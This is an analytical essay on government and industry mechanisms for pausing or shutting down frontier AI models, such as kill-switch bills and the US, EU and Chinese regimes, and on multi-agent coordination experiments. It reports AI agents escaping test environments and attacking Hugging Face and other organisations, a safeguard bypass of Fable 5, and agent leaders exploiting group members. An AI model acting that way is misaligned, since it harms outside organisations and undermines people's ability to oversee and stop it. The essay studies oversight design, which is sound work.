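Together, the two pauses interrupted some of OpenAI's most important training for about 25 days in less than three months. OpenAI says the extra security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed for the output it covers.

A developer bears the full cost of pausing a training run but only some of the damage if it keeps going. Suppose that pausing for a day costs $2 million, and that continuing carries a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so pausing is worthwhile. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $1 million, and the pause looks like a waste of money. Even people on call who aren't greedy may get this wrong, because they know that a false alarm will annoy their colleagues the same day, while a real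 danger will probably cause no harm.

Competition makes it harder for a developer to stop on its own. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's proposal. It wants shared rules that would require every developer to prove its safeguards before passing agreed limits. OpenAI has an interest in this argument, since shared rules would slow its rivals as well, but the reasoning is sound.

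Rival developers can't easily agree among themselves to pause. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could order every developer in its territory to pause at once, so that none lost ground to another at home. That could remove one of OpenAI's reasons for hesitating to shut down a model. This seems to me a better argument for central authority than speed, because an official can't shut down OpenAI's model faster than OpenAI can.

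### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

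Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It would cover an operator that offers such a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. They could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

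In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democrats' fourth most senior post, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January. If it became law, the department would have 90 days to write the rules.

The bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack began in a test, and the models involved in July and September were both unreleased. Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude a model in its first months on the market, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The bill is therefore most likely to miss the newest models, which would be the most dangerous ones in a fast takeoff.

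The reporting deadline is also long. If the bill had covered the September incident and OpenAI had taken all 15 days to report it, the department would have heard about it on 5 October, four days after the pause ended. In fact, OpenAI told the public on 25 September.

The largest fine, $20 million, would threaten some companies much more than others. A system that earned $500 million a year would bring in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might prefer to pay while it argued in court.

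Still, the requirement to keep a working switch could be valuable even if the department never gave an order. OpenAI's automatic stop failed when it was needed in September, and regular tests might have revealed the fault. Stan reports that on 18 September, two days before that incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order directing officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and to test it regularly.

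A third proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision to stop a model with the companies. They know the most about the model but also lose the most by stopping it. Senator Rand Paul blocked the proposal in September.

California's freedom to go further may depend on Congress. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shutdown power isn't on that list, but a state that couldn't require incident reports would have trouble knowing when to shut a model down. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but no bill text had followed by late that month.

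### Who decides, and on what grounds

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that plans for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

The July bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It is less clear whether an order would shut off one version of a model, every version, or all the copies that other companies run under licence. In July, OpenAI missed a version when it thought it had shut down the whole model family. An order that named only the model in the news might leave a nearly identical one running, but shutting off everything might deprive hospitals and businesses of a service they rely on.

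The most worrying part of the bill is the grounds for an order. The department could intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model carrying out a risky action its developer didn't intend. Agents do this fairly often, and one that deleted a customer's files by mistake might qualify. Lieu's statement limits the power to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but leaves largely open how serious the incident itself must be. Colgan and colleagues use a narrower definition from RAND, a research institute, which requires both that human oversight has failed and that the consequences could be catastrophic.

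Loose grounds make false alarms more likely and the power easier to misuse. A secretary who disliked a company's politics could threaten to shut down its main product over a minor incident, and the threat alone might be enough to make the company give in. The duty to consult offers little protection, because the secretary could ignore the advice. Even if each of the three officials had a veto, by Tsebelis's reasoning they would hardly check one another, since they all work for the same president. An official close to a developer could also refuse to act when the danger is real.

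Congress could reduce both risks without losing much time. The bank guarantee of March 2023 needed three approvals but took only a weekend, because Congress had settled the procedure in advance. A similar rule for AI could require an independent body to approve any order that lasted more than a day or two. An order would take effect at once, and a mistaken or malicious one would soon lapse without that approval.

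## How government AI authorities have performed so far

Congress has passed no law for shutting down AI models, but in June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order that took two models offline the same day. The European Union and China also have agencies with power over AI models. A government can be slow to write rules but quick to react to an event, or the reverse.

| Government | Writing the rules | Reacting to an event |
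|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 days from the president's order to a voluntary framework | Forced a new model offline within ten days of its release, but gave no known order over the July attack on Hugging Face |
| European Union | 63 months from the first proposal to enforcement powers | Sent questions 10 to 13 weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack |
| China | Three months from draft to final text, and one more until it took effect | Little public evidence |

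### The American review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, decides which models count, using a classified test of hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design the procedure, and a White House official said they met the deadline, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios,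 2026).

The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026). Conner had set out the argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group because the government had asked it to. A company that had just seen its rival lose two products would be reluctant to refuse such a request.

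The government let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch. Officials had seen the model's capabilities before the limited launch, so the full review took longer than 12 days. They also reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but the length of that review isn't public. Sam Altman stressed that the Astra review was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

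Much else about the reviews is unknown because the White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, lists what a developer can't find out:

- which capabilities trigger a review
- when the 30 days begin, and what happens when they end
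- how the government chose the roughly 100 organisations with early access
- how to appeal

De Mooy wants developers to be allowed to release a model when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That would stop an overloaded office from holding up harmless models indefinitely. It would also make the office's speed matter more, because a developer could release a dangerous model by waiting for the period to end.

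### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work. Anthropic released Fable 5 soon after the June order, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around its safeguards, and Amazon reportedly told the government.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to order Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

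Fable 5 had been public for at most ten days when the government stopped it, including the time Amazon took to find the weakness. This is the best evidence so far that a central authority can stop a frontier model quickly. But the government only made the decision, after Amazon had found and reported the weakness.

The decision may also have been a false alarm. Anthropic said other models could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only after spending hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Outsiders can't tell who was right because the government didn't publicly identify a specific threat.

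Restoring access took much longer. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and that its spokesman presented this as diligent work. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after agreeing to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The two sides negotiated in private, so the next company has no clear precedent to follow.

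The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to write down its evidence before suspending a widely used model and to show that evidence to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Written evidence might have helped Anthropic, which could have contested it in an appeal. The order Anthropic faced lasted only 19 days, so the 30-day limit would have made no difference.

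### The attack that followed clearance

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the government cleared on 8 July, was one of the two that attacked Hugging Face. The attack's first recorded action came that evening, Washington time.

This doesn't show that the reviewers made a mistake, because GPT-5.6 may have been safe enough for customers, who would use it with all its safeguards on. But the American system reviews models before release, and this danger arose during a developer's own test. In a fast takeoff, the most capable models might do much of their work inside the company before any release.

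The FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, according to Reuters sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). It isn't clear whether the FBI told anyone responsible for AI. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). An export control order like June's would have been a poor way to stop the test, because American employees could have kept it running.

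*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the think tank IAPS, points out that what officials learned depended on what the companies chose to disclose. The same was true in August, when OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

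In late September, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement had no deadlines until December, when a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence announced some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, 163 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

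### Who influences the American review

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models under agreements with developers, but it has no power to restrict them. Its 2026 budget was $10 million, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). The government's contract for the CVE catalogue was worth about four times as much. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that the centre could use more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. The centre's director resigned in July after three months, the second change of leadership in that time, according to MeriTalk.

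In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings while agencies carried out the president's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If the reports are right, outside researchers lost a source they could have used to check the government's judgement.

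AI companies had some success in shaping the rules. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with each model, while the signed order gives it 30 and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Coleman reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI saw a draft of the framework, and that the final version excludes open-source models. Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open-source models, had staff at the meetings where officials discussed them.

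None of this proves regulatory capture. A shorter review also benefits the public if most models are harmless, and a sensible regulator asks companies whether its rules will work. But normally other people can comment too. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies have read the rules, and that officials largely left out open-source developers.

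There are also signs of political influence. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and in March labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. In June, another department shut off the company's models. OpenAI received a request instead of an order, although it cooperated sooner. Conner accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but the dispute makes it hard for outsiders to trust the decision.

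The Center for American Progress is close to the Democrats, so we would expect it to be critical. But *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, also warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

### Five years to a European power

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, so lawmakers had to add some after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for those models until 2 August 2026. That was more than five years after the proposal, though lawmakers deliberately gave companies and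 officials the last two years to prepare.

The European Commission has strong powers on paper. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, a far greater threat than California's $2,500 per violation.

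The Act also has a public threshold. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, so a developer can usually predict whether the strictest rules will apply. De Mooy warns that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms and a little additional training can make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold. The NSA's test measures hacking ability directly, but officials need time with a model to run it, and developers can't see where the limit is.

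OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack 12 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was looking into both companies and had sent them questions that month, including whether the attacks had affected European organisations. It sent those questions about nine to eleven weeks after the enforcement powers began.

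Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). California, which had no specialist AI regulator or comprehensive AI law, had already sued OpenAI in November. The attack had ended long before, so these dates measure how fast the Commission and California investigated, not how fast they could stop an attack.

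The Commission may also lack the authority to punish what happened. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the European rules have much the same gap as the American review.

European officials also depend on companies for information. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on how officials define "serious incident". The Act's definition includes deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Stolen source code and passwords don't clearly fit, so a developer could decide in good faith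 that it didn't have to report their theft.

When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned a staff of about 140, though many of them work on matters other than frontier models. A staff of that size is respectable for a new regulator, but they have to understand systems that much larger companies change every month.

Industry influence was easiest to see while lawmakers were writing the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and wanted companies to regulate themselves instead. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules. They won some concessions, but the binding rules survived, perhaps because 24 other governments and the European Parliament also had a say.

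### China's quick rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft. The EU's AI Act took about 15 times as long to go from draft to taking effect.

The comparison somewhat favors China, because the CAC was adding to existing laws on data and algorithms and didn't need parliamentary approval. A fairer European comparison might be the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, though China was still about twice as fast. Experts began drafting the code with nearly 1,000 participants in September 2024 and published it in July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

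The CAC acted quickly but still corrected its draft rules after comments from companies and academics. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that training data was accurate and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final rules asked companies to take effective measures to improve the data and dropped the three-month limit. They also exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the Chinese public. An internal test like OpenAI's in July would probably be exempt too.

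Companies must register a public chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch if it could influence public opinion. On 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the public. Later reviews could be slow. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one Hangzhou company failed its first test for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process took months. American developers now also complain about unclear standards.

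It is much harder to find out how fast the CAC reacts to a dangerous event. The CAC launched a campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2025, and by June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. That shows it can act against many companies within weeks, but not how long those products had been causing harm. Coleman mentions that the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in 2026, but describes no response by Chinese regulators, who may have responded privately. After Wuhan, a lack of public reports from China is poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

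The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is also an office of the Communist Party and doesn't claim to be politically independent. Its rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The James Madison Institute, an American advocacy group, warns that Washington could drift towards a similar veto over what AI products may say. A regulator that checks both political speech and technical safety may also assign its limited staff to political speech, because its superiors will notice a chatbot that insults them sooner than one that can hack a power station.

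### The case for patience

All these bodies are new to this work. A column in Semafor compares AI review to aviation in the 1920s and argues that the White House is hiding very little, because officials are only beginning to work out what to test. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the American order is useful even though it is voluntary. Any binding system would need a reliable way to tell when a model has become dangerous, and the NSA is now building one.

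The officials also met some short deadlines, such as having the review framework ready within 60 days. The order had asked for a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but the White House took 42 days to announce it, according to S&P Global (2026). Bloomberg reported the European Commission's plans barely four months after the Commission gained its new powers.

Inexperience can explain a crude test or a slow first investigation, but not why the American framework is secret. Secrecy also makes an immature test harder to improve, because outside researchers can't look for its mistakes. Older agencies can be slow too. The FAA was 60 years old when it waited for proof about the 737 MAX, and the Federal Reserve had supervised banks for more than a century before Silicon Valley Bank failed.

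## Whether AI decision tools help central offices more than networks

Regulators and response teams can now use AI themselves, so past response times may be a poor guide to future ones. If AI helps central offices more than scattered actors, a central authority could respond faster than they do, even where it used to be slower. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) gave the classic reason for doubting central control, which is that an economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is sailing half empty, or who has spare stock when deliveries stop.

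Hayek's argument was largely about speed. He thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, and that people who see the change can respond sooner than a board that must first collect everyone's knowledge and then send out orders. Statistics don't solve this, because they lump together things whose differences may matter to the decision. Local people also need to know something about the wider economy, and he argued that they learn this from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, though few of them know why it is scarce.

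Warnings about dangerous AI have no market price. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they were dealing with the same agents only by comparing notes. Hayek also accepted that a body of experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge. A central office could therefore know more than anyone about testing models for hacking skills, but less than the engineer on call about what a particular model did last night.

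### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case for local control by turning knowledge that people used to carry in their heads into data that a head office can copy, and by letting the head office process far more of that data.

Their model compares a company whose head office owns everything with one whose N local managers own their own branches. Head office can coordinate only K branches at a time. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the value of that effort without head office, as a fraction of its value with head office. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

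λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are ten managers and α is 0.2. If head office can handle only two branches, centralising is guaranteed to be worthwhile if coordination makes effort more than 6.2 times as valuable. If AI lets head office handle all ten, that threshold falls to 1.24 times. Centralising may also be worthwhile below these thresholds. The formula measures value rather than speed, and it assumes that head office receives local knowledge undistorted once AI can record it.

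Retail chains provide some early evidence. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples, and from 1987 a private satellite network gave Walmart's head office a live view of sales in every store. These systems handled routine daily decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI does worse on rare cases, for which it has little data, and that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions to local information are especially valuable. A fast takeoff would be both rare and turbulent, so both exceptions would apply. In the recession study, companies that delegated more held up better, which is further evidence for local decisions in turbulent periods.

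In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply, the economist Avi Goldfarb notes that AI could also move knowledge outwards, by passing head offices' know-how to local people. The owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched the performance of teams without it. By the same reasoning, a small evaluator might be able to run tests that now require a government laboratory. Goldfarb doesn't predict which effect will be stronger, and he warns that spreading these abilities also makes cyberattacks easier.

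### Learning from false reports

Both sides of that exchange mostly assume that the data are reported honestly. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) consider rulers who receive distorted reports because they punish criticism and promote officials for good figures. The paper argues that a system trained on those reports learns the distortions. Its forecasts then seem to confirm what the ruler already believed, and carry more weight because a computer produced them. Democracies have biased data too, but critics there can point out the mistakes. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) called these arguments "plausibility claims" and welcomed a proper test.

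*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, argues that more repression leaves less useful information for training AI. According to Farrell, Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company used to score how politically sensitive a post was. Because users censor themselves, the posts contained little of what people might write in a crisis. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved the model, while adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

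So a government that silences its own citizens can partly make up for the lost information with data from freer countries, as Yang also observes in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*. A central AI authority might find this harder. If developers hid their failed tests from it, its best alternative sources would be rival companies, outside evaluators and whistleblowers, the same groups that pluralists want to protect.

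For a central office, the source of the data may matter more than the quality of the model. Even a powerful forecasting model would have predicted hardly any new cases if it had relied on Wuhan's official figures in mid-January 2020. A model that read hospital records directly, as Lv and colleagues' proposal would allow, might have provided a warning.

AI can shorten the acting stage for a central authority, but the same tool can also destroy the reporting stage. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how China's automated censorship handled jokes about Xi Jinping's remarks on immortality. When one user sent such a joke to a colleague on WeChat, a messaging service, it disappeared from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. Li Wenliang's warning about the new virus reached his colleagues before the police reprimanded him, but an automatic filter that recognised the subject could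 have blocked it.

### Targets, patches and agreement

The best-known AI tool for a central office is the American military's Maven Smart System, which gathers satellite images, drone video and other data on one screen and suggests targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven had matched the efficiency of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although 20 years of progress in ordinary software must explain some of the reduction. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one user could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. However, the system identified tanks correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and its accuracy fell below 30% in snow.

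Maven mostly speeds up decisions about things that sensors can already detect. In the earlier imaginary 40-day response, noticing the danger took 20 days and deciding took six. Deciding 2.7 times as fast, as Maven does, would save a little under four days, while halving the noticing time would save ten.

AI can already help independent defenders notice dangers, as it did at Hugging Face, and it is starting to help them act. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge. The seven finalists' systems searched free software for flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired them without human help. Together they found 54 flaws and patched 43, taking about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Log4j's volunteers needed 16 days, though they were repairing a real flaw and had other jobs. The finalists agreed to release their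 systems as free software, so a central agency's prize money paid for tools that anyone who maintains a program can use. Users must still install each patch, and the repair of Heartbleed stalled at that step.

Networks are slowest when their members must agree, and AI may help there too. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is a pair of language models designed to find common ground in small groups. Each member writes an opinion on a question. One model drafts several joint statements, the other predicts how each member would rank them, and the system shows the group the statement with the broadest predicted support. Members criticise it, and the system revises it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system on more than 5,000 people in Britain and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were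 less divided afterwards.

This could shorten the deciding stage when people disagree because they misunderstand one another or dislike the wording. It would help less when someone is using a veto to bargain. For example, redrafting the euro rescue fund would not have given the Slovak opposition the early election it wanted.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can give AI agents the same task many times and change only how the agents are organised, which they can't do with governments in a real pandemic. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The instructions told them to catch 95% of cases and keep the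 average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both.

The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

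The teams failed at stages that also matter in human institutions. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies for the sepsis teams. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring them to refer concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one of the eight programmers, who could change anybody's work. This supports giving a named person clear authority, as OpenAI plans to do for pausing its tests. But the lead worked among the programmers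 and could fix a fault without asking, so the result doesn't support sending every report to the top.

The nine agents were building parts of one product, so they resembled departments of a company more than independent regulators. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests something closer to a pluralist arrangement, in which each agent has its own user and their goals compete for a shared resource. A single coordinator serving everyone did better than these teams in all four settings.

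In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared a limited computing budget. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which reduced the number of active agents from between two and three to fewer than two. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents rose from about three to four. Only GPT-5.6 Sol resembled the human volunteers in earlier experiments, who were individually less likely to act in larger groups, though the chance that somebody would act did not fall.

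In another setting, which had a deadline, 17 to 52 agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. With Opus 5, teams got 70.5% of urgent patients seen in time and rebooked the patients they displaced, while the coordinator managed 84.3%. The researchers then told every agent in the teams not to offer patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. A coordinator with the same instructions might also have improved, but the result shows that a network with good shared rules can do very well without a coordinator. Holmes made the same point about emergency rooms.

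A third setting shows why a fix has to address the stage that failed. Agents shared a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone sent the request to the agent that completed it, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of those runs. Similarly, the British report on the atomic bomb was sent to Briggs, who left it in his safe. The researchers reran the failed runs. When only a designated lead could place the order, 47.4% of the Opus 5 runs succeeded, barely more than the 45.5% that succeeded with no change. When the system blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

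The coordinator in these experiments also received every user's request directly, an advantage Hayek thought no central office could have. *Worse Together* is therefore a good test of whether one decision-maker uses complete information better than many who each hold a part. It can't show how well a central office would do if people sent it late or false reports.

### Leaders who exploit their members

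Neither experiment gave the agent in charge a reason to abuse its position, but *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) does. In its simulations, 30 agents could stay independent or join groups that split a fixed cost. A group's leader could take money from its members, and any member it exploited would leave at the next opportunity.

The threat of leaving works best in small groups. If members split a fixed cost of $1 equally, losing one member from a group of three, including the leader, raises the leader's share from 33 to 50 cents. In a group of ten, the share rises only from 10 to 11 cents, so the leader loses little. With the values used in the simulations, groups of three to seven were large enough to be worth joining and small enough for the threat to restrain the leader, at least in theory.

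In practice, the agents kept forming groups of that size and then outgrowing them. Members were exploited in 53% of their later rounds when everyone started under one leader, compared with 42% when everyone started independent. Leaders kept almost all the gains from cooperation either way, partly because they could replace members who left.

The simulations didn't measure speed, so for AI governance this result is a warning about capture and other abuses that need correcting. Letting members choose among several authorities restrained the leaders only a little. A developer that disliked its national AI authority would have even less choice, unless it moved abroad. But leaders in the simulations gained by exploiting their members, and there were no courts, elections or newspapers, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a real regulator would misuse its power.

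All three studies are also limited as evidence about human institutions, because researchers changed the agents' behaviour with a few sentences of instructions. The Federal Reserve's examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for their careers, and written instructions would have done little to change that belief. The experiments apply much more directly to future response teams of AI agents, which governments and companies will need if events move too fast for people.

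### When everyone uses the same model

Responders, whether human or AI, may be relying on the same few models. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports on groups of nine agents that all ran on one model and had to divide up requests for shared resources. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of six jobs out of eight. Adding a different number to each agent's instructions raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.12. The overall mix of requests was almost identical in both cases, so the improvement came from agents in the same group no longer making the same choice. Different numbers didn't help Haiku agents, which chose the same option whatever numbers they received.

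Identical choices are especially harmful when the group is looking for danger. In the earlier example, five actors who each missed 20% of dangers would all miss the same one only 0.03% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Now suppose that half of each actor's misses come from a blind spot in a model they all use. All five then miss 10% of dangers, about 300 times as many. Adding 50 more actors with the same model wouldn't help, but adding one actor who makes just as many mistakes, unrelated to the others', would reduce the figure to 2%. Shared errors do lead to fewer false alarms, because actors who make the same mistake stop one safe training run instead of several.

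Buying a different model may not be enough to make an actor's mistakes unrelated to those of other actors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues put two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, in nearly 2,000 identical situations as group leaders. The models agreed on whether to begin exploiting more members 66% of the time. Given how often each chose to do so, unrelated choices would have matched about 53% of the time. Some of the extra agreement is harmless, because both models were responding to the same facts. Models from different companies might agree less often, but they learn from much of the same text.

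A central office that relies on one model has the same blind spots as a network whose members all use that model. The office can buy several models and compare their answers without having to persuade anyone else. A network may end up with several models by accident because its members choose for themselves, or with one if a single product is cheapest. The worst case would be an authority that approved only one model for every defender in the country, because an attacker who found something that model missed could use it against all of them.
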